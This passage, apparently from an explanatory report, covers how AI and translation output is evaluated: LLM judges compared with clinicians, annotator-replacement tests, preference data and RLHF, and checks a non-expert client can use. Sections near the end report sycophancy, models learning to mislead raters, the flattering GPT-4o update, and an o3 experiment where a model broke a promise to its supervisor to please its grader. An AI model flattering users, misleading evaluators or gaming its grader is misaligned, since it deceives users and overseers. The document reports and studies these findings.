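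Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five LLM judges on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Some answers were written by language models and others by clinicians. Six clinicians and the five judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The researchers called a judge equivalent on a criterion if its expected score was at least 95% likely to be within 0.2 points of the clinicians'.

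| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent | Effect of length on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | – | 1.20 |

The last column shows how much the odds of a higher score rise when an answer is one standard deviation longer. Gemini was generally lenient and GPT-5 generally harsh. The clinicians favoured answers written by clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own model family.

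Matching the clinicians' average is a lenient test, because a judge could match it while flagging different answers. As in the studies described earlier, the model judges agreed more with each other than with people. Kappa averaged 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. The judges also found almost no demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, although the clinicians saw it in some.

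The researchers repeated the test in Kinyarwanda. MedGemma's ratings became more lenient and moved further from the clinicians' ratings, GPT-5's became harsher, and GPT-OSS's unexpectedly moved closer to the clinicians'. Even the most expensive model judge cost about 12 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda, compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

These results look much worse than HealthBench's, where OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria it tested. Williams and colleagues suggest that the criteria may explain the difference. HealthBench's physicians wrote specific requirements for each question, such as naming a medicine and its dose, and the judge only checked whether an answer met them. In Rwanda, the judge had to determine what good care would look like. This fits the review's finding that judges do best on structured tasks. A client may therefore get more from its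 experts by having them write the requirements than by having them score every answer.

Using several judges does not reliably help. In Rwanda, the best weighted jury was equivalent on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the middle verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. When one judge was wrong about a HealthBench answer, the other three repeated its verdict 56% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four of its judges were more permissive than the stricter of two clinicians.

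In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), by contrast, a jury of language models matched the scores of expert panels more closely than a second panel of people did. But the second panel re-scored only 30 cases, while the jury's figures came from 300. Clients can't tell from such mixed results whether a model judge will suit their own task, so they need a way to test one.

### The alternative annotator test

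*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human raters. The procedure compares the model with individual raters, since even good raters sometimes disagree with their colleagues.

1. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 items, chosen at random.
2. The tester sets one person aside. For each item, the tester measures how closely the model's rating matches those of the remaining people, and how closely the absent person's does.
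3. The tester calculates the share of items on which the model was at least as close as the absent person (M), and the share on which the person was at least as close as the model (P). Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether M is greater than P − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that the model is cheaper.
5. The tester repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

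Suppose three translators and a model mark 100 translations as safe or unsafe. With the first translator set aside, the model is closer to the other two on 15 items, the translator is closer on 10, and they tie on 75. M is then 0.90 and P is 0.85. If ε is 0.10, the test statistic is

t = (P − M − ε) / (s / √n) = (0.85 − 0.90 − 0.10) / (0.5 / √100) = −3.0

Here s is the standard deviation across items of the difference between the two results, and n is the number of items. If the model fell short by the full allowance, a value this low would occur only about twice in 1,000 tests, so the model beats this translator. It needs to beat one more translator to pass.

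On nine of the ten datasets in Calderon and colleagues' experiments, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt. Because of ε, a model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than a person.

The test also treats the other raters as the standard. Suppose one translator notices a tenfold overdose that the other two and the model miss. When that translator is set aside, the model matches the remaining two and wins the item. A model can therefore pass by missing the same errors as most of the raters, so the raters should be people who would catch important errors. Calderon and colleagues describe a version that compares the model with a single expert, which suits a client who trusts one person's judgement more than the group's.

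The original test needs the same people to rate every item, which is not the case in many datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program draws three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares the agreement before and after. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than a tenth. If Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The program repeats this on many random resamples of the items, and the model passes if it stays within the limit in about 95% of them.

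With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each model raised this to 95, though some of that increase may be luck, since each model had several attempts. Omar and colleagues say about 100 items are often enough. They advise against the test when agreement among people is below 0.2, because there is then little shared judgement for a model to preserve.

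A pass applies only to the kind of output tested. If a developer later trains a system to score well with the judge, or the system starts making new kinds of error, the client needs new human ratings and a new test.

### Prediction-powered evaluation

A client can also use a metric that would fail such a test, as long as people rate some of the output. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference* to compare translation systems. The metric scores all the output, people score a random sample of it, and the method uses the sample to correct the metric.

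1. Two systems translate the same segments, and the metric scores both translations of each one.
2. The evaluator picks some segments at random, and raters score both systems' translations of them.
3. For each segment, the evaluator subtracts one system's score from the other's, separately for the raters and the metric.
4. The evaluator combines the averages of these differences:

estimate = raters' difference + λ × (metric's difference on unrated segments − metric's difference on rated segments)

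The weight λ depends on how closely the two sets of differences rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the raters' scores. Any constant bias in the metric appears in both terms inside the brackets and cancels out.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 segments and its translators rate 100 of them. A positive difference means that system Y is better than system X.

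| | Average difference, Y − X |
|---|---|
| Translators, 100 rated segments | +3 |
| Metric, the same 100 segments | −4 |
| Metric, the other 900 segments | −3 |

The metric wrongly favours X. But it also indicates that the rated segments happened to be a little kinder to X than the rest, by 1 point. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points for both the translators and the metric, with a correlation of 0.7 between them. The best weight is

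λ = covariance / ((1 + rated / unrated) × variance of metric's differences) = 280 / ((1 + 100/900) × 400) = 0.63

The estimate is then 3 + 0.63 × (−3 − (−4)) = 3.63 points in Y's favour.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | −3.1 | −4.3 to −1.9 |
| Translators alone | +3.0 | −0.9 to 6.9 |
| Both combined | +3.6 | 0.7 to 6.6 |

Combining the metric with the translators' ratings shows that Y is better. Using only the metric, the hospital would have confidently chosen X, and using only the ratings, it could not have ruled out a tie. It would have needed about 179 rated segments to get the same precision from translators alone.

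When unrated segments greatly outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings a metric saves is roughly the square of its correlation with human scores. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half, but one of 0.3 saves only 9%. The correlation must be between metric and human score differences between systems on individual segments, so a metric that ranks systems well overall may still save little.

Gao and colleagues tested the method by drawing samples from six WMT datasets in which people had rated everything. Intervals from GEMBA alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The combined intervals came close to 95% and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. But with few rated segments, the standard calculation can produce too many significant differences, so the researchers offer a permutation test, which is more reliable in small samples.

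The rated segments must be a random sample. If the translators rate only the short, easy ones, the correction will not fit the rest. The method also treats the raters' scores as correct, so if a metric overlooks wrong doses, the method corrects for this only if the translators notice those errors.

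## Collecting preference data to train models

A model trained on inaccurate ratings learns to produce output that raters wrongly rate highly. How much harm this does depends on whether the raters make different mistakes or err in the same direction.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose, as before, that a rater prefers a smoothly written answer that gives the wrong dose of a child's medicine over a clumsy one that gives the right dose.

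The developer uses this choice to train the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its *loss*, a number that shows how badly its scores fit the rater's choice:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

The fraction is the probability of the rater's choice under the Bradley–Terry model, with e^r as an answer's strength.

| Reward model's scores | Probability of the rater's choice | Loss |
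|---|---|---|
| Right dose 2 points ahead | 12% | 2.13 |
| Both level | 50% | 0.69 |
| Wrong dose 2 points ahead | 88% | 0.13 |

When raters prefer a wrong answer, training raises its score and lowers the right answer's. If 60 of 100 raters comparing the same two answers prefer the one with the wrong dose, the average loss is lowest when that answer scores log(60/40), or about 0.41, points higher.

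The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this training, whose full name is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(β × r) / constant

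Here β is how strongly the developer optimizes for reward, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the reward is in an exponent, a small advantage in reward can turn a rare answer into the usual one.

### Careless mistakes and shared ones

Suppose the language model gives the wrong dose 10% of the time before this training. The table compares training it on preferences from two groups of raters. The careless raters all notice the wrong dose, but they click at random on 40% of comparisons. The misled raters never click at random, but smooth writing fools 60% of them.

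| | Careless raters | Misled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the wrong dose | 20% | 60% |
| Answer with the higher reward | Right dose, by 1.39 | Wrong dose, by 0.41 |
| Wrong doses before training | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong doses after training, β = 5 | Under 0.1% | 46% |
| Wrong doses after training, β = 10 | Under 0.1% | 86% |

As with voting, more ratings would cancel out the careless group's mistakes but not the misled group's. On a leaderboard, the misled raters would also favour the wrong system, but that system would keep giving the wrong dose 10% of the time.

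Careless mistakes can still do harm. Usually only a few raters compare each pair of responses, so their mistakes have to cancel out across many similar questions, and there may not be many questions about a rare disease.

Shapira and colleagues study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They prove that training increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β × r) than correcting ones, where r is the reward and β is how strongly training optimises for it. The increase is small if the model almost never agreed with the false belief before training. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. Raters also seem to favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026)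 cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and others, in which answers matching a user's views were more likely to win.

Unwanted behaviour can spread even when the reward is correct. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology to describe how:

change in a trait = covariance of the trait and ω

ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step. A trait becomes more common if it tends to appear in answers that training makes more likely, whether or not the trait is why they were rewarded.

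They tested this on a very small language model, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer from the user, and they rewarded the model only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. During training, following these suggestions earned more reward than guessing among the four options. A larger model that could do the arithmetic would have gained less by following them.

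### Marks out of five or choices between two

Translation researchers trained models on 148,000 star ratings that an e-commerce company had collected from users for about 70,000 translated product titles, but the results were disappointing. The same methods worked with simulated, cleaner ratings, so unreliable user ratings were the likely cause.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compared two ways of collecting ratings. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of different quality. Sixteen students fluent in both languages gave each translation a mark out of five, while 14 others chose the better of each pair or said they had no preference. The researchers trained one reward model on the choices, using the loss given above, and another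 on the marks, minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual marks. They then used each model to train a translation system.

| | Marks out of five | Choices between two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after adjusting for harsh raters | 0.28 | – |
| Raters' agreement with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Strength of reward model's correlation with a reference-based metric | 0.22 | 0.13 |
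| System's BLEU score (27.0 before training) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The raters agreed with each other about as much when choosing the better translation as when marking each one, although people often assume that choosing is easier. They were more consistent with themselves when choosing, but chance could explain the difference. Marks produced the better reward model, perhaps because they record how good each translation is and not only which is better.

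The gain in BLEU came only partly from the students' ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained the reward models on 90,000 translations that a program had scored against references, to keep the models from memorising the 800 rated translations. Training the system directly on those 800, with no reward model, gained only 0.5 points. Dropping the least consistent half of the raters who gave marks raised agreement to 0.51 but barely improved the system, possibly because averaging over 16 raters had already removed most of the random error.

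Developers of language models mostly adopted pairwise preferences, which raters give by choosing between two outputs. A follow-up, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), pointed out that researchers had promoted these preferences for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating how reliable the preferences were.

This was part of a wider failure to draw on earlier work. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and automatic metrics do the same job, since both give text a score that should match human judgement. Yet in a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations between the two fields made up less than 10% of the total. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, did not evaluate its reward model or cite earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation.

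Gehrmann gives an example of the problems this separation can cause. Researchers who built a benchmark for reward models had concluded that hard translation comparisons needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022. From English into Chinese, it picked the translation that people had rated higher in 86% of comparisons, while GPT-4o, a much larger model, did so in 80%. From Chinese into English, CometKiwi's figure was only 59%, against GPT-4o's 77%, so the metric was a useful baseline but not a general replacement.

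A translation metric covers one task, while a chatbot's reward model has to score everything from poems to refusals according to the developer's own policies. With both tools, a score becomes less trustworthy once a developer has trained a system to raise it, as WMT's 2025 automatic ranking showed.

### When raters want different things

Random error is a poor description of most disagreement in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of chatbot answers. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

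| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements between raters. When one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, and neither side was wrong. But errors contributed to up to a quarter of disagreements, and developers should not treat a dispute over a false statement as a difference in preference.

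Standard reward models barely distinguish such splits from agreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings to predict marks on a five-point scale. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, and by 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A language model trained on these scores would learn the long or short style almost as firmly as if every rater had preferred it.

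*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters disagree, a standard reward model ranks answers by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it. Suppose 100 raters rank three answers.

| Raters | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
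| 55 | A | B | C |
| 45 | B | C | A |

A gets 55 × 2 = 110 points, B gets 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145, and C gets 45. B wins, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. If the developer shows raters every pair equally often, the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores B 0.53 higher than A. The model then predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, when only 45% do.

B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. But the developer never decided to favour compromise. If raters had seen only A and B, A would have won, so the result depends on which other answers were in the data. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 55 raters falsely rank B last, A keeps its 110 points, C rises to 100 and B falls to 90, so their favourite, A, wins.

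The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear. Real datasets meet neither condition, so the Borda count is only a guide to what a particular reward model will do.

Choices also don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention a grant for those with low incomes. Suppose 80 students find this slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while 20 learn how to pay for their studies and gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant produces a net gain of 320 points, but the students would vote against it 80 to 20. No method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, however many it has. Marks preserve some of this information if raters use the scale in similar ways.

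### Which population did the rating?

If people want different things, a developer's choice of raters partly determines whom the model will please. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose, many of them controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

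The models' ranking changed with who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and one of Mistral's ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the order of the leading models also changed between random samples of 100 people. The ranking also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything.

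Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group pick one model for everyone. The models picked by a random sample of 100 white Americans suited the US population as a whole at least as well as those picked by a representative sample, but they suited non-white participants less well. An average over the whole population would have hidden this difference. No single model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one was the favourite only 45% of the time when participants compared it with three others.

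The models date from 2023, and the researchers told them to keep their answers to about 50 words, so the rankings themselves are out of date. The participants all spoke English and did paid online work, so PRISM probably understates how much people differ.

### Ways to handle the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. In the simplest version it learns an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, using the loss

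loss = −log Φ((μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(σ²_chosen + σ²_rejected))

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The developer can then use a score near the bottom of an answer's range as its reward. Suppose a divisive answer averages 6 with a standard deviation of 3, and another averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Their 1st percentiles are −1.0 and 2.7, so the developer would favour the second answer despite its lower average.

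They tested the idea on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models then scored answers to "jailbreaks", requests written to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
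| Trained on harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Trained on both, with one score | 25% | 68% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores, using the 1st percentile | 13% | 66% |

The cautious reward model preferred about half as many harmful answers as the ordinary one, with little loss in helpfulness. The same model preferred 32% of the harmful answers when it used its average scores, so the improvement came from the caution. The method would also penalise an honest answer to a question that divides people. It offers no protection when raters share a mistake, because there is then no disagreement to detect.

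A developer who knows why raters disagree can train a separate reward model for each group or purpose. The table's first two rows show how different the results can be. However, often nobody records the reason, for example when raters don't realise they have interpreted an instruction differently. The developer must also decide how much each group's reward should count, which reopens the original dispute but makes it easier to see.

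Written criteria settle some questions before rating starts, and Gehrmann notes that reward models which score answers against such criteria have become popular. Criteria suit facts better than values. PRISM's participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, and opinions varied widely. What participants said they wanted in the survey also correlated only weakly with what they valued in their conversations, so a developer who writes criteria from a survey may get a model that the respondents do not prefer.

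For the medicine question, a written rule that the dose must be correct is clearly better than a vote. Separate groups, or asking the user, would work better for deciding how long the answer should be.

### Confident answers

Methods for handling disagreement do not correct a bias that raters share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for such a bias in how crowd workers respond to confident answers. They instructed language models to write some answers cautiously and others "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". One group of workers marked errors in the answers, another gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves.

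The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Better answers may sound more confident, which could partly explain this correlation but not the missed errors.

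Asking separate questions did not fully solve the problem. When the researchers showed workers an answer to a different request, the workers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts independently of the request. A poor first impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts, though they did not mark the answer down for repetition or formatting.

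It is less clear whether training on such ratings makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models of similar rated quality. But they compared only a few models, which differed in many other ways.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured people's judgements of a model's output before and after its training. Raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program.

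| Task | Change in how often raters approved | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41% and 65% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 47% and 70% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | Up by 18 points |

The outputs were hardly more often correct after training, so the higher approval was mostly unearned.

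These figures need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward model never received the stories. The language model received only their beginnings. In about 86% to 88% of cases, these left out the information needed to answer, so the model could learn to sound right but not to be right. In their full account on the conference blog ICLR Blogposts, they describe rerunning the general version of the story task with complete stories, a newer language model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%.

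They did not repeat the tests with human raters. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text. Wen and colleagues' results are poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading. They are more relevant to cases where the reward can depend only on how convincing an answer sounds, such as when raters cannot check a dose.

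### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, so OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

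Tests before release had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Users' approval was part of the reward and was then used to test the result, so the test was unlikely to reveal the fault in the reward.

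Written criteria did not prevent the failure either. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release checked whether the update followed that rule. The company has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when user tests look good.

### Learning to please the grader

In all these cases, a model learns a particular habit that raters reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can learn a more general habit of doing whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader here is an automated process that scores the model's output.

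Such a model is hard to recognise, because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore trained copies of the same model on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set said that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training, broke the promise.

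| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 other coding evaluations, models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend varied in strength. The usual fix for a bad habit, adding training examples in which it fails, may not work here, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will also do well on those examples. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, even suggests that more varied training makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely.

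No human raters took part in the o3 experiment, and OpenAI does not release models at that stage of training. But a reward model built from human choices is also a grader. Better raters can correct a model that has merely learned to sound confident, but if the model has learned to seek approval, replacing the raters may only change which rating mistakes it exploits.

### What developers publish about their raters

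Outsiders can judge a reward model's likely biases only if they know who rated the answers, what instructions the raters had and how often they agreed. The PRISM dataset, for example, links every rating to an anonymised profile of the participant, and Kirk and colleagues report that they deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

NVIDIA originally released HelpSteer2 with each pair's ratings combined into one result and the pairs with the most disagreement left out. Anyone who trained on that version would have seen more agreement than there was among the raters. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ratings with the help of the dataset's creators. Agreement between raters, measured by a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.39 in HelpSteer2 and 0.27 in MultiPref.

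OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually frank for a report on a commercial model. OpenAI lists the kinds of reward and testing it used and admits that it overruled its testers' doubts. It does not say how much weight each reward had, how many users were in the trial or how many testers objected. It also does not say who supplied the judgements behind the main reward signal, what instructions they followed or how often they agreed. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the account whether anyone able to check a dose ever rated the model's answers about medicine.

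## What a client without expertise can do

A hospital that cannot find out how a developer tested its model will also struggle to judge the model by using it. If a family misreads a Somali leaflet and the child recovers anyway, nobody notices the mistake, and if the child gets worse, the illness may be to blame. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the economic term *credence good* for such a product, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example, because a driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

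### The market for translations

Translators know far more about their work than most of their clients do. Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón (2016), in *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators*, compare this with the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay a good car's price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls. Something similar seems to have happened on ProZ.com, a website where translators bid for jobs. Bidding drove prices down at first, and trustworthy translators left. Elsewhere online, swindlers copied real translators' CVs and sold raw machine translation under those translators' names.

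Palmer (2026), in *Beyond words*, reports University of Surrey research on translation companies. When clients can't see what a better service would give them, they choose by price, and they often assume that a recommendation to pay more is self-interested. The companies have an interest in blaming price for lost sales, but their complaint is what the theory predicts. Palmer adds that free tools make the problem worse, because clients see plausible output and conclude that translation is simple and should cost little.

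Fluent output also removes the warning that readers used to get from garbled wording. A parent will suspect a mistake on reading about "changes in poetry" after surgery, but not on reading the wrong dose in a smooth sentence.

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

The hospital could try a product for a month and ask its staff how they liked it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) shows why the answers might mislead. In the study, 162 Americans each worked with one of six GPT and Claude models. They first saw a web page that described their model correctly or presented it as a stronger or weaker one, then used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

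Before starting, people who thought they had a stronger model than they really did rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who thought they had a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, not on how it was described.

The researchers also looked at what predicted how much a user's impression changed. The figures below show how much that change rose, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor.

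| Predictor | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| User's gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither figure for quality differs significantly from zero. However, GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with human raters' scores (0.30, about the same as between two humans), which would weaken any link with quality. Whether a model met expectations is also an opinion about the model, so it unsurprisingly predicts another opinion. The random assignment provides stronger evidence, because a false description alone changed the ratings.

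These users could at least see the images and read the messages they had made. A hospital that can't read its leaflets has even less evidence of its own to check a sales pitch against, so it should hide the companies' names from everyone who rates or tries the products.

### Translating back, and other automatic help

The cheapest check is to have a program translate the Somali page back into English. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a situation close to the hospital's in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023). They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions into Chinese, and three bilingual physicians agreed on how dangerous each translation was. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese then decided which translations they would give to a patient, first without help and then with it. As help, 35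 of them saw a back-translation by the same program, and the other 30 saw a metric's rating of how much of the meaning had been preserved.

The metric's ratings and the back-translations both improved the physicians' decisions. Physicians who saw the ratings did better overall when the researchers weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, but those who saw back-translations caught more of the dangerous errors. Nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. Only two of those nine received the metric's lowest rating, and another two received its highest.

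A back-translation can contain mistakes from either translation, so a correct Somali page can look wrong. The greater danger is that the second translation can undo a mistake in the first. If a system translates "keep an eye on the wound" word for word, the result may be nonsense in Somali, yet translating it back word for word restores the original English. An English term the system left untranslated also comes back intact. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people booked hotel rooms in a language they didn't know. Back-translation greatly increased their confidence but didn't improve the translations.

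A client has good reason to have a page checked if its back-translation is bad, but a good back-translation doesn't justify skipping the check. Translating back with a different program should help, because it is less likely to reverse the first program's mistakes.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared back-translation with three other aids. Seventy-three English speakers who knew little Spanish read 20 pieces of COVID-19 advice, each with a Spanish translation, and decided whether the translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the translations were safe. Participants decided first without help and then again with one of the four aids.

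| Aid | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Error highlights | A metric's marks on the Spanish text, coloured by severity |
| Explanation | A language model's short assessment of the translation |
| Back-translation | The Spanish translated back into English |
| Question table | Questions about the advice, answered once from the English and once from the back-translation |

Everything except the highlights improved people's decisions, and the question table helped most. For a leaflet, the table might list the question of when the child should take the medicine, with the answers "after meals" and "before meals" side by side. The reader can compare those answers, whereas a highlight on a Spanish word means little to someone who can't read it. The highlights and explanations led more people to change their decisions than the other aids, but they also led more people to abandon a correct one.

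These aids do not make a monolingual client a safe reviewer. Only 25 of the 73 participants got more than 70% of their decisions right, when guessing would get about half. Participants were also better at recognising good translations than bad ones, but a hospital most needs to catch the bad ones. The errors were probably easier to spot than most, because they were planted, and bilingual raters had largely agreed on the examples used. The question table also relies on back-translation, so it can't reveal an error that disappears when the text is translated back.

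### Credentials and second opinions

A client who can't judge a page can try to judge whoever produced it. Pym and colleagues found that verifiable experience counted for more in the market than a degree. Professional accreditation still had value, but people could forge it, so a client should confirm it with the issuing body and speak to earlier clients. A high place in a directory may mean little, since ProZ.com always listed paying members first. The site also had a certificate based on the European standard EN 15038, which translators could qualify for through a degree or years of documented work. Such a standard helps exclude impostors, but it can't show that a particular leaflet is right because it covers only the people who do the work.

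Australia may have the world's most developed system for certifying translators and interpreters, but Pym and others report that up to a third of practitioners there say they are likely to leave the profession. They conclude that certification alone can't offset low pay, deceptive business practices and the other pressures that make good people leave.

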